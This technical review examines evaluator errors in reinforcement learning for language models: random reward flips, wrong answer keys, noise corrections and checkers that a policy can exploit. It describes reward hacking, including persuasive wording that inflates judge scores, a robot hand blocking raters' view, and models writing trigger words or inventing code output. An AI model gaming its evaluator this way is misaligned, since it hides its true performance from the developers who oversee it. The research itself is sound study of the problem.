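# Evaluator Noise and Evaluator Errors That a Trained Policy Can Induce

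## Evaluator errors sorted by cause

An evaluator error, in the training of an AI system, is a gap between the score that a piece of the system's work receives and the score it deserves. During training, a language model writes many answers, an evaluator scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. An error in the scores can therefore turn into a habit of the model. Some errors occur because of how the model writes. For example, if an evaluator accepts wrong answers because they sound confident, training can make the model sound confident more often, which leads to more of the same error. Other errors would occur whatever the model wrote, as when an evaluator misreads one answer in ten purely by chance, and the model can't exploit these by changing its tone.

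### The training loop

Researchers call the model in training a *policy*, meaning a rule that turns a task into an output. The evaluator may be a person, another model or a program. The *true reward* of an output is the score it should get by the designer's intended standard, and the *observed reward* is the score the evaluator gives. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) formally models how the two are related. Each state of the environment has a true reward, a fixed function may distort it, and the agent observes only the result. In one example, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, so the function returns the maximum reward there regardless of the true reward.

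When an evaluator only passes or fails outputs, a *false positive* is a wrong output that it accepts and a *false negative* is a correct output that it rejects. The designer decides what counts as wrong. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that a right answer reached by faulty steps is a false positive if the designer wanted valid reasoning. It is not an error if the designer wanted only the answer.

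In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard comes from people. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences, typically by showing a person two answers and asking which is better, and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those preferences. Finally, they let the first model write new answers and adjust it towards those the reward model scores highly. Crowd workers still supply such choices for the strongest models. The September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the work that Anthropic commissions.

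Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a checker, which tests whether the final answer matches an answer key or the code passes its tests. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the policy write several answers to one problem, then subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the checker accepts four answers out of eight, each accepted answer gets about +1 and each rejected one about −1, and training makes the accepted ones more likely. A wrong answer that the checker accepts gets the same +1 as a right one, and Gupta and Joshi note that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts.

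A checker that compares strings may wrongly treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. Test suites tend to make the opposite error and accept incorrect code, since no finite set of tests covers every input. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) treats both reward models and verifiable rewards as proxies for a true reward that developers can rarely specify exactly.

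### Changing the wording and nothing else

An error's cause can be found by changing only the *presentation* of the misjudged output (its tone, length, format, supporting argument, and what it shows or leaves out) while keeping the task and the correctness of the answer fixed. The evaluator then judges each version, many times if its verdicts vary. If no change of presentation affects how often the evaluator errs, the error is *exogenous*, and no change of policy will make it more or less frequent on that task. If some change does, the policy can cause the error through presentation, and an error caused this way is *induced*.

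Let *a*(*x*, *c*, *p*) be the probability that the evaluator accepts an output on task *x* with correctness *c* and presentation *p*. The errors are exogenous when *a* depends only on *x* and *c*. If *a* also varies with *p*, the policy can raise its chance of acceptance by changing presentation alone. In an older, related use, Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, apply "exogenous" to the part of a reward signal that varies outside the learner's control and slows its learning.

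Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, ran almost exactly this test on language models that grade mathematics. They had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors to problems from six benchmarks, had people check the solutions, and asked judging models to score them from 0 to 5. Then they asked again after adding persuasive language, such as a claim that an expert had validated the answer or that the judge had supported such reasoning before, without correcting the errors. On problems from the AMC, a mathematics contest, an appeal to the judge's own past assessments raised GPT-3.5-turbo's average score from 3.88 to 4.19, a gain of 8%. Across four judges and six benchmarks, mentioning the effort behind the solution raised the score in 23 of 24 combinations. Pleas for sympathy did so in only 7, and with one Qwen model they lowered the score on every benchmark,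 so which wording works depends on the judge. The shifts are mostly small, and the judges date from 2025 or earlier. The experiment establishes that wording can cause these errors, but it didn't train a policy, so it leaves open whether training would find the wording.

It is tempting to skip the intervention and simply compare averages, say the mean score of all confident answers against that of all hesitant ones. But the confident answers may also be longer, or better. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, describe a set of responses in which the very negative ones happen to contain more typos. The averages could then suggest that a reward model favours positive sentiment when in fact it responds only to the typos. What one wants instead is the average treatment effect,

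E[*R*(*X*, *Y*(1)) − *R*(*X*, *Y*(0))],

where *R* is the reward, *X* the prompt, and *Y*(1) and *Y*(0) two versions of a response that differ in one attribute and in nothing else.

Such perfect pairs are hard to produce, because a language model that flips the sentiment of a text will often correct the spelling too. Reber and colleagues therefore flip the attribute, flip it back, and compare the two rewritten texts with each other rather than with the original. Both texts then contain the incidental corrections, so their effects on the reward cancel. This works if the corrections do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and if their effect on the reward adds to the effect of the attribute.

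The test also assumes that presentation should not affect the score, which is easy to grant for arithmetic but often not for preference training. According to Lambert, much of what RLHF adds is style. In his example, someone panicking about a talk the next day might get a blunt reply or a warm one. If the designer wants warmth, scoring the warm reply higher is not an error.

Exogenous errors need not be random. *Random noise* is exogenous error that arises by chance, independently of everything about the output except whether it is correct. A wrong answer key also causes exogenous error, but the error is consistent. If the key to a true-or-false question has "false" where the answer is "true", every correct answer fails and every incorrect one passes, every time and in any wording, because of a mistake by whoever wrote the key. If a question has more than two possible answers, the correct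 answer still fails in every wording, but the only wrong answer that passes is the one in the key, so a policy that happened to give that answer would be rewarded. Gupta and Joshi report wrong references for 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems.

Much of the literature divides these errors differently. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026), for example, separates random noise from *systematic* errors, which depend on the task and the output. A faulty answer key and a checker that passes anything containing a certain keyword are both systematic, but the policy can induce only the second error, by writing the keyword. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive *exploitable* when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

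A policy can induce evaluator errors without intending to. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe an experiment where people used flat images to rate a simulated robot hand's attempts to grasp an object. The hand learned to move into the raters' line of sight to the object instead of towards it, because the raters could not tell the difference. Positions that looked right scored well, so they became more frequent. Casper and colleagues list this case separately from mistakes that raters make through boredom, haste or inattention, many of which would happen with any output.

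An evaluator's error rate depends on both the evaluator and the policy, so a measured rate goes out of date when either one changes. Egashira and colleagues built a checker that rejected correct answers whenever they were in English. At the start of training, it rejected nearly every correct answer. Then one of the models learned to answer in Chinese, and the rate of false rejections fell quickly, although the checker's rule had not changed. In this case the policy learned to avoid the evaluator's errors, but a policy can also learn to give answers that cause more of them.

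We cannot tell from the observed rewards alone which errors are at work. Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of this by constructing, for any world, a second world in which the true rewards are reversed and the distortion reverses them back. The robot sees the same rewards in both worlds, but whatever does well in one does badly in the other. Unless the designer can rule something out in advance, a robot rewarded for both standing in the shower and baking cakes cannot tell which reward is false, and any strategy's worst-case loss is at least half of the largest loss possible. Someone has to supply outside knowledge of which outputs are correct, and the intervention test depends on that knowledge too.

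### Errors that come back

Two evaluators can accept the same share of wrong answers and still have different effects on the policy they are used to train. Suppose each accepts all correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. The first *redraws* its errors at every evaluation, so the same wrong answer, submitted a hundred times, passes about twenty times. The second has *frozen* errors, so it accepts the same 20% of wrong answers every time. A frozen error is a *repeatable error*, which is a mistake the evaluator makes every time it evaluates the same output on the same task. A single pass through a large batch of answers would not distinguish the two evaluators.

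Suppose training is only a filter. In each round, the policy writes answers, the evaluator removes those it rejects, and the policy then writes new answers in proportion to those that remain. At the start, 60% of the answers are correct. After one round with either evaluator, 60 correct answers remain for every 8 wrong ones, so 88% of the output is correct. In the second round, the evaluator that redraws its errors catches four-fifths of the remaining wrong answers, which raises the share of correct answers to 97%. A third round raises it to 99.5%. With frozen errors, the second round removes nothing because the evaluator always accepts the wrong answers that remain, so 12% of the output stays wrong however long the filter runs.

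Real training is gentler than a filter, but the same quantity drives it. Shang and colleagues analyse a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients. In the simplest case, where the outputs share no features, the score from which the policy computes an output's probability changes at the rate

π(*y*) · (*r*(*y*) − *V*),

the output's current probability times the margin by which its reward exceeds the policy's average reward *V*. Redrawn errors give every wrong answer the same expected reward, which lies below that of correct answers as long as the evaluator accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. No wrong answer has a lasting edge over another. A frozen error hands one particular wrong answer the full reward on every trial, so training can select it.

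Because of the first factor in the formula, the probability of an output that the policy almost never produces barely changes. Shang and colleagues prove that over a fixed stretch of training, false rewards on sufficiently improbable outputs leave the policy nearly unchanged. A frozen error therefore has little effect until the policy is likely enough to produce the outputs that the evaluator misjudges.

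Experiments on noisy rewards differ in whether the same errors recur. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, flip unit test results at random, with new draws each time training returns to a problem. In some runs, one draw flips the results for a whole group of answers, but these errors do not recur on the next visit either. They state that their controlled experiments do not model persistent blind spots. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studies persistent errors in the short test suites that developers use for code. Such a suite accepts the same wrong program on every attempt, which makes the error "a standing reward for a specific wrong program on a specific task". By the intervention test, the policy can influence these errors, because one wrong program passes where another fails. The result depends on which bug the program contains,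 so friendlier comments in the code would not change it.

RLHF can turn an annotator's random error into a repeatable error in the reward model. An annotator who picks the worse answer out of fatigue might pick the better one tomorrow, and Casper and colleagues include a term for random noise in their description of how people give feedback. The finished reward model's score has no such term. Developers fit the model to the choices they have, and during the training that follows, it normally gives the same text the same score each time. Random errors largely average out in the fitting when there are many labels, but some may remain when there are few.

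An evaluator error can recur with a feature that many texts share, such as a confident tone, and not only with one exact text. A person may judge the same confident answer differently from day to day, but if they pass confident answers more often than plain ones on average, that advantage recurs in every batch, and training can select for confidence.

### An example with numbers

In this example with invented figures, a policy answers 60% of its questions correctly and its evaluator responds to tone. For comparison, the evaluator in the last row reverses 20% of its verdicts at random.

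| Evaluator and wording | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Approval when 60% are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to tone, plain wording | 90% | 20% | 62% |
| Responds to tone, confident wording | 95% | 50% | 77% |
| Random flips, any wording | 80% | 20% | 56% |

Out of 100 plainly worded answers, the evaluator who responds to tone approves 54 of the 60 correct ones and 8 of the 40 wrong ones, 62 in all. With confident wording, the evaluator approves 57 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, 77 in all. Approval rises by 15 points, although no more of the answers are correct. Three of the extra approvals go to correct answers and twelve to wrong ones, so the wrong share of approved answers doubles, from 13% to 26%. *Youden's J*, the share of correct outputs accepted minus the share of wrong outputs accepted, falls from 0.70 to 0.45. The evaluator's habits have not changed,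 but they separate right from wrong less well on what the policy now writes. This is a small case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once someone optimizes the measure.

With random flips, the expected approval is 0.2 + 0.6*c*, where *c* is the share of correct answers, so wording does not affect it. To raise its approval from 56% to 77%, the policy would have to answer 95% of the questions correctly. Random flips weaken the signal and can slow learning, but a lasting rise in approval still means that the policy is answering more questions correctly.

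A developer who tests the tone-sensitive evaluator only once, before training, can badly overestimate the policy's accuracy. Testing on plain answers, the developer would find that the evaluator accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones, and would therefore expect an approval rate of 0.2 + 0.7*c*, where *c* is the fraction of answers that are correct. When approval later reached 77%, the developer would conclude that the policy now answers 81% of its questions correctly, although the true figure would still be 60%.

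## Randomly flipped rewards

In the simplest form of exogenous error, a checker grades every answer correctly, but each grade is then reversed at random with a fixed probability. Researchers can study this error closely by adding random reversals to an accurate checker's grades and comparing training with and without them.

### The learning signal under random flips

Let *r* be the true reward of an answer, 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Let *f* be the false-positive rate and *n* the false-negative rate. A wrong answer earns 1 with probability *f*, so its expected observed reward is *f*. For a correct answer the figure is 1 − *n*. The difference between them, 1 − *n* − *f*, is Youden's *J*, and one formula covers both cases:

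E[observed reward] = *f* + *J* · *r*.

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. If a share *c* of the answers is correct, the expected mean is *f* + *J* · *c*, and the subtraction leaves

(*f* + *J* · *r*) − (*f* + *J* · *c*) = *J* · (*r* − *c*).

With a perfect checker, the result would be *r* − *c*. The false-positive rate no longer appears as a separate term, and the noise only multiplies the expected signal by *J*.

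If a checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, *J* is 0.7. For a policy that is right half the time, the mean reward is then 0.55, so correct answers score on average 0.35 above the mean and wrong ones 0.35 below. With a perfect checker, both differences would be 0.5. If the checker accepts half of all answers regardless of correctness, *J* is zero, both expected rewards equal the mean, and the policy has nothing to learn from. If it accepts 50% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, *J* is −0.1. Correct answers then score on average 0.05 below the mean, and training makes them rarer.

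GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which the flips change. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that the full factor is *J* · σ/σ̃, where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and σ̃ is that of the observed rewards. In the example, the change in standard deviation hardly matters while the policy is right half the time. Once the policy is right 95% of the time, the true rewards barely vary but the flips keep the observed rewards varying, and the factor falls from 0.70 to 0.45, so noise slows training most near the end.

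Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this into a forecast for a whole training run. In their simplest case the policy has one right and one wrong way to answer a problem, and the probability *p* of the wrong one changes at the rate

d*p*/d*t* = −η · (*J*/σ̃) · *p*²(1 − *p*)²,

where η is the learning rate. Only *J* can change the sign of the right-hand side. If *J* is positive, *p* falls towards zero, however weak the signal. If *J* is zero, *p* stays where it is, and if *J* is negative, *p* rises towards one. On this account noise with a positive *J* changes how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. The policy must produce a correct answer now and then, since nothing moves when *p* is exactly one. The equation also describes the average over very many samples, and a real run can stray from it.

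### Experiments with random flips

To test the forecast, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems, using GRPO with eight answers per problem. Test suites supplied the true verdicts, which they flipped at set rates. They ran each setting five times, with two passes through the data per run. They then measured how many of 594 held-out problems the model solved on the first attempt. Before training, it solved about 13%.

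| *J* | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The results change direction at zero, as the equation predicts. Every run stopped after 1,410 steps, so the results don't show whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up with the clean one.

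The two rows with a *J* of 0.3 differ by 1.4 points, so false positives did more harm than false negatives here. Rad and colleagues' equation for the push, *J*/σ̃, fits this difference better than their result on late training, which they connect with it. In that result, the error shrinks as 1/*t*² if the checker never rejects a correct answer and only as 1/*t* if it sometimes does, which favours the checker with the false positives, though it did worse. Under the equation, at 13% accuracy, a checker that accepts few answers produces rewards with a small standard deviation and a push of about 1.6, while the checker that accepts most answers, right or wrong, gives about 0.7. Groups of eight narrow the difference, because many groups scored by the first checker contain no accepted answer and give no training signal. By the same equation, the order reverses once the policy is right more than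 half the time, which this model never came near. False positives may therefore be worse only on hard problems, at least where the errors are random.

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, used much heavier noise on a stronger model, with little loss in accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on a pool of 57,000 maths problems, with four answers per question, and gave all four answers the opposite reward on randomly chosen questions. With 40% of questions flipped, the model's score on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 maths problems, rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without flips. At 50%, where *J* is zero, training collapsed.

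Plesner and colleagues show that in GRPO, flipping every reward in a group reverses the sign of each answer's normalized score without changing its size. At a flip rate *q*, the average score is therefore 1 − 2*q* times its clean value. At 40%, three in five updates push the policy in the right direction and two push it in the wrong direction, which leaves a fifth of the original push. Lv and colleagues used PPO, an older algorithm that compares each reward with a learned prediction instead of the group's mean, but the averages work out the same way.

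The run with 40% flips levelled off within the same 150 steps as the clean one, although it had only a fifth of the signal and should have learned more slowly. Qwen probably needed little training. In another run, Lv and colleagues ignored correctness and rewarded stock reasoning phrases such as "First I need to", and the score still peaked at 70.21% before it declined. The benchmark may also overstate the ability of Qwen models. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes such gains to contamination, meaning that the pretraining data included the test problems. On uncontaminated calculation problems, accurate rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B steadily, random ones brought marginal and unstable gains at best, and inverted ones made its performance collapse. The 72% score is therefore good evidence that heavy random noise need not ruin training, but weaker evidence that the model learned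 much mathematics from the noisy rewards.

Plesner and colleagues found a similar tolerance with Qwen3 8B on simple Python problems. Without flips, the model scored 0.890 late in training, where 1 means passing every test. Whole-group flips at rates up to 20% lowered the score by less than one percentage point, a rate of 30% lowered it by two, and rates of 40% and above lowered it far more. However, their validation set has only 90 problems, and the 95% confidence interval for the change at a 20% rate runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

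Flipping rewards separately for each answer did more damage than flipping them for a whole group. At a flip rate of 10%, Qwen3 8B's final score was 0.883 with whole-group flips, compared with 0.884 without flips. It fell to 0.863 with separate flips for each answer and to 0.852 with separate flips for each test result. GLM4 9B, a model from another developer, also did worse with separate flips. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs. Lv and colleagues had assumed the reverse and flipped whole questions because they thought scattered flips would only slow convergence.

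Both kinds of flip give an answer the same expected reward, but their effects differ because GRPO rescales rewards within each group. Suppose all eight answers in a group are correct. Flipping all eight rewards leaves them equal, so the policy doesn't change. Flipping only one leaves seven 1s and a 0, which GRPO rescales to +0.38 and −2.65, so the update pushes the policy strongly away from a correct answer. These pushes cancel on average, but they make training more erratic, and all-correct groups become more common as the policy improves.

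### Where the tolerance runs out

Lv and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B, and at a flip rate of 30% its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to zero, although *J* was 0.4 and the equation above predicts slow learning. They blame the model's weak reasoning, and *Mirage or Method?* (2025) likewise finds that tolerance to noisy rewards depends on how well a model already fits the task. PPO may have added to the problem. When a weak model gets all four answers wrong and their rewards are all flipped, GRPO makes no update because the rewards are equal, whereas PPO reinforces the wrong answers because the rewards are above its prediction. These errors still average out over many questions, but a model can lose the ability to answer at all before they do.

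Random flips can also cause a permanent loss, rather than only slowing learning, when training uses a *KL penalty*. Developers often subtract this penalty from the reward to keep the policy from drifting into nonsense. It is based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and grows as the policy's distribution of outputs moves away from that of the starting model. Training settles where any further gain in reward would be offset by the added penalty. Random flips shrink the average gain in reward but leave the penalty unchanged, so the policy settles closer to the starting model, even with more training.

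Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the odds of a correct answer at the balance point are the starting model's odds times e^(*J*/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. With a starting accuracy of 50% and a deliberately strong penalty of β = 0.5, a perfect checker brings the policy to 88%. A checker with a *J* of 0.5 brings it to 73%, and more training won't raise that. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that noise also lowers GRPO's final accuracy. The drop in accuracy depends on the penalty, and in Rad and colleagues' analysis it disappears as β goes to zero.

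El Mansouri and colleagues trained five small models for a fixed number of passes with a KL penalty, mostly using Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division. Random flips lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. The largest loss came at a *J* of 0.1, when Llama-3.2-1B fell from 65.69% to 34.98% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The loss also varied widely between models at the same *J*. On the harder MATH benchmark, at a *J* of 0.3, Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.2 points and Qwen3-4B lost 27.4.

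Some of this is probably due to the setup, which left out *clipping*, a limit on how far one update can change an output's probability. Gupta and Joshi point to a short follow-up test in the same work, where restoring clipping raised the noisy result by about 6 points.

### Wrong answer keys

A wrong answer key is also exogenous, but it produces the same error every time the question appears, so training cannot average the error out. Lv and colleagues' experiment could not have shown the effect of these recurring errors. If each step used 128 questions, the 150 steps covered about 19,000 of the 57,000 problems, so hardly any question came up twice.

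If a question's answer key is wrong, every correct answer fails, so *J* is zero or negative on that question. If most keys in the dataset are right, the average *J* can still be high while training pushes the policy the wrong way on some questions.

Earlier work by Shao and colleagues trained a model on answer keys that were supposedly all wrong. Its accuracy on MATH-500 came within 5% of the result with correct keys, which suggested that wrong keys hardly matter. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, inspected 20 of those "wrong" keys and found that 8 were right, either because the problem had several valid answers or because the checker had failed to recognize an equivalent form. They then screened the whole set with GPT-5 models and manual checks, and removed 16.4% of it.

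When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained again on the remaining 12,769 problems, it scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than the same model trained on correct keys, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in a box. Smaller shares of wrong keys did less harm, with wrong keys on 10% of the problems lowering the score by about 1.5 points.

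The wrong keys were mistakes that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had itself made, so the policy could easily reproduce them, and it received on average 149% more reward from them than from the correct keys. Like other repeatable errors, a wrong key affects training only if the policy can produce the answer it rewards, as *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* also points out. It is therefore puzzling that when Zhu and Kang used random keys, such as an arbitrary whole number, the model ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it had started, since a policy seldom matches a random number. The rare matches may have done the harm, because they used groups of 16 answers, and if only one answer in a group matches the key, GRPO gives it a score of almost +4.

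Human mistakes do comparable damage. BIRD is a dataset of questions paired with database queries that answer them. Zhu and Kang examined 600 of its training examples, found errors in 372 and corrected them by hand. They then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original and the corrected versions. The models were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original version. This is the most realistic of the comparisons because nobody designed the errors, and it is evidence against concluding from the coin-flip results that careless labels are generally acceptable.

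### Correcting for known error rates

If the error rates are known, it is possible to undo the scaling. Cai, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, treat the checker as a noisy channel with separate rates for false positives and false negatives, and derive what they call a backward correction. In the notation used above, the standard form is

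corrected reward = (observed reward − *f*) / *J*.

For the checker with *f* = 0.2 and *J* = 0.7, the corrected reward is 1.14 for an accepted answer and −0.29 for a rejected one. A correct answer is accepted 90% of the time, so its average reward is exactly 1. A wrong answer is accepted 20% of the time, so its average is exactly 0. Each individual reward is still wrong, and dividing by *J* spreads the rewards further apart the smaller *J* is.

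Subtracting *f* from every reward and dividing by *J* has no effect by itself in GRPO, because GRPO already subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also estimate what the standard deviation would have been without the flips. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so there the correction increases the reward's contribution to the update and restores its balance with the KL penalty. Egashira and colleagues describe Cai and colleagues' correction as effectively a change in learning rate.

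By correcting for known flip rates, El Mansouri and colleagues recovered much of the accuracy lost to noise in many of their runs. On GSM8K at a *J* of 0.5, the correction raised Qwen3-0.6B from 65.92% to 70.58%, compared with 74.33% without noise. Llama-3.2-1B, under lighter noise, rose from 59.84% to 71.04%, above its noiseless score of 65.69%. Removing the effect of noise can't explain a score above the noiseless one, so the correction must also have helped in some other way. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest regularization, and another possible explanation is a larger effective learning rate.

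In practice, the error rates have to be estimated. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training problems, altered numbers in half of the correct solutions to make them wrong, and counted a reward model's mistakes on both halves. One reward model accepted only 2.0% of wrong solutions but rejected 39.2% of correct ones, and correcting for these errors raised Llama-3.2-1B's score from 52.52% to 59.21%. On programming problems, with a reward model that accepted 53% of wrong programs, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

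The method assumes that *J* is positive, that the same two error rates apply to every question, and that these rates stay constant as the policy changes. It also assumes that mistakes on doctored solutions resemble mistakes on the policy's own. None of these assumptions can be relied on when the policy can trigger the errors, and wrong answer keys already mean that the rates differ between questions. Zhu and Kang tested another of Cai and colleagues' methods, the forward correction, on data with half the keys wrong. Even when given the true noise rate, it did not consistently improve on plain GRPO. Models trained with it on the uncorrected BIRD data scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than those trained on the corrected version. An average rate does not show which keys are wrong, and rescaling every reward by the same amount cannot make training favour the right answer when the key rewards a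 wrong one.

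## A checker that rewards a particular word

If a checker accepts every answer that contains the word "python", a policy can earn full reward by using the word and ignoring the question. A policy can't exploit random flips in a checker's verdicts this way. Egashira and colleagues built this checker and several other deliberately faulty ones, then trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, against each one.

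The task was arithmetic, with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A correct checker for such sums is easy to write, so every answer got two scores. The faulty checker's score trained the model, and the correct checker's score only recorded the true reward. At this difficulty, both models started with roughly 20% of answers correct and reached about 90% when trained with a correct checker. Training used a close variant of GRPO for 500 steps, each with 64 questions and four answers per question. No question came up twice, so only faults that recurred across questions could shape the policy.

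### Two parts of the gradient

With *r* again standing for the true reward, let *e* be the checker's error, which is +1 for a false positive, −1 for a false negative and 0 otherwise. The observed reward is *r* + *e*. Training changes the policy's parameters along the gradient of the expected observed reward, the direction in which it rises fastest, and this gradient has two parts:

∇E[*r* + *e*] = ∇E[*r*] + ∇E[*e*].

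The first part is what a correct checker would give. The second part points towards more false positives and fewer false negatives.

With random flips, the policy can change the expected error only by changing how many of its answers are correct. The second part then equals −(1 − *J*) · ∇E[*r*], so it lies on the same line as the first, and the two add up to the first part scaled by *J*. When the error depends on wording, the second part points in a different direction, which may lead away from correct answers.

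Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse a checker that accepts all correct outputs and some wrong ones. Let *G* be the probability that the policy gives a correct output, and *H* the probability that it gives a wrong one that the checker accepts. The expected observed reward is *G* + *H*. If training follows the exact gradient, the two probabilities change at the rates

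d*G*/d*t* = ‖∇*G*‖² + ∇*G* · ∇*H*,

d*H*/d*t* = ‖∇*H*‖² + ∇*G* · ∇*H*.

The shared term is negative when changes that increase accepted errors also reduce correct answers. Suppose ∇*G* has length 1, ∇*H* has length 3 and their inner product is −2. Then *G* falls at a rate of 1 while *H* rises at a rate of 7, so the observed reward rises at a rate of 6 while the policy gets worse. The rates of change of *G* and *H* sum to ‖∇*G* + ∇*H*‖², which is never negative, so accepted errors must rise at least as fast as correct answers fall.

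Accepted errors can also reinforce themselves, because they contribute to the gradient in proportion to their share of accepted outputs. The more common they become, the more they influence the next update. They don't always become more common, because learning to prefer correct answers to rejected ones can also make correct answers more likely relative to the accepted errors. In a simulation by Moya and colleagues, accuracy improved when errors made up 10% of accepted outputs at the start. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. In Zhang's study, training did not amplify errors even though the short test suites kept accepting the same wrong programs.

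Someone trying to cheat the checker would search for outputs that it wrongly accepts. Following ∇E[*e*] amounts to the same search, although nobody intends it and the policy needs no model of how the checker works. A false-positive rate measured before training describes the outputs the policy produced at that time, and training then moves the policy towards outputs that the checker wrongly accepts more often.

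### Delay, plateau and collapse

After training, Egashira and colleagues tested the models on 500 new questions. The table gives the share of single attempts that were correct.

| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
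| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The checker that penalized a formatting mark only caused a *delay*: the true reward lagged behind the clean run but ended up close to it. The models first stopped using the mark and then learned arithmetic as usual. When a checker makes only false negatives, the policy still has to answer correctly to earn any reward, so the outputs with the highest observed reward are also correct. Even the checker that led Qwen to answer in Chinese only caused a longer delay. OLMo avoided the penalty by padding its answers with repeated English words until the language-identification software no longer classed them as English. But if a checker rejects every answer in some domain, the policy receives no signal there and cannot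 improve.

The near-miss checker caused a *plateau*, in which the true reward rises but levels off well below the clean run. For a sum whose answer is 79.637, the checker accepted anything from about 71.7 to 87.6. By about step 50, the policy had learned to come close enough that almost all its wrong answers passed, which raised the false-positive rate to nearly 1. Exact answers received no more reward than close ones, and when all four answers to a question pass, their rewards are equal and the update is zero.

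"Certainly" led to a plateau for much the same reason. The model opened with the word and then worked through the sum, mostly correctly, but the word alone was enough to earn the reward. Qwen could still find the answer. With sixteen attempts at each question, it got at least one right on 90.0% of questions, compared with 91.0% after clean training. However, it did not gain reliability on a single attempt.

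Rewarding the word "python" led to *collapse*, in which the true reward falls during training. The models wrote Python code for the sum instead of just adding the word to their usual solutions, then invented the code's output because they could not run it. The harm came from this behaviour replacing the arithmetic, not from the word itself. In one example, the model reported −33.054 where the answer was 79.637.

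The same pattern appeared across three random seeds, with two other training algorithms and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, but not in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned. It never wrote "python", so the fault that rewarded the word had no effect. But the near-miss checker, which had only held back the base models, made this model collapse at all but the strictest tolerance. These results agree with the theory of Shang and colleagues, in which the harm from a reward error depends on both the error and the starting policy.

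Egashira and colleagues also tested faults that occurred only some of the time. When the checker accepted wrong answers containing "python" with 80% probability, Qwen's accuracy began to collapse but started recovering around step 100. At 50%, the model didn't exploit the word. This is probably because a wrong answer containing "python" now earned 0.8 or 0.5 on average, while a correct answer always earned 1. At 0.8, using the word still earned far more than the policy's average answer at the start, but correct answers earned even more, so training could eventually favor them. When the word always works, a wrong answer containing it earns as much as a correct one, so the reward doesn't move the policy back toward correct answers.

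### Which triggers do the damage

To explain why one word stalls training and another ruins it, Egashira and colleagues define the *conditional advantage* of a trigger *t*:

*C*(*t*) = (1/|*S*ₜ|) · Σ *A**(*y*ᵢ), summed over the outputs *y*ᵢ in *S*ₜ.

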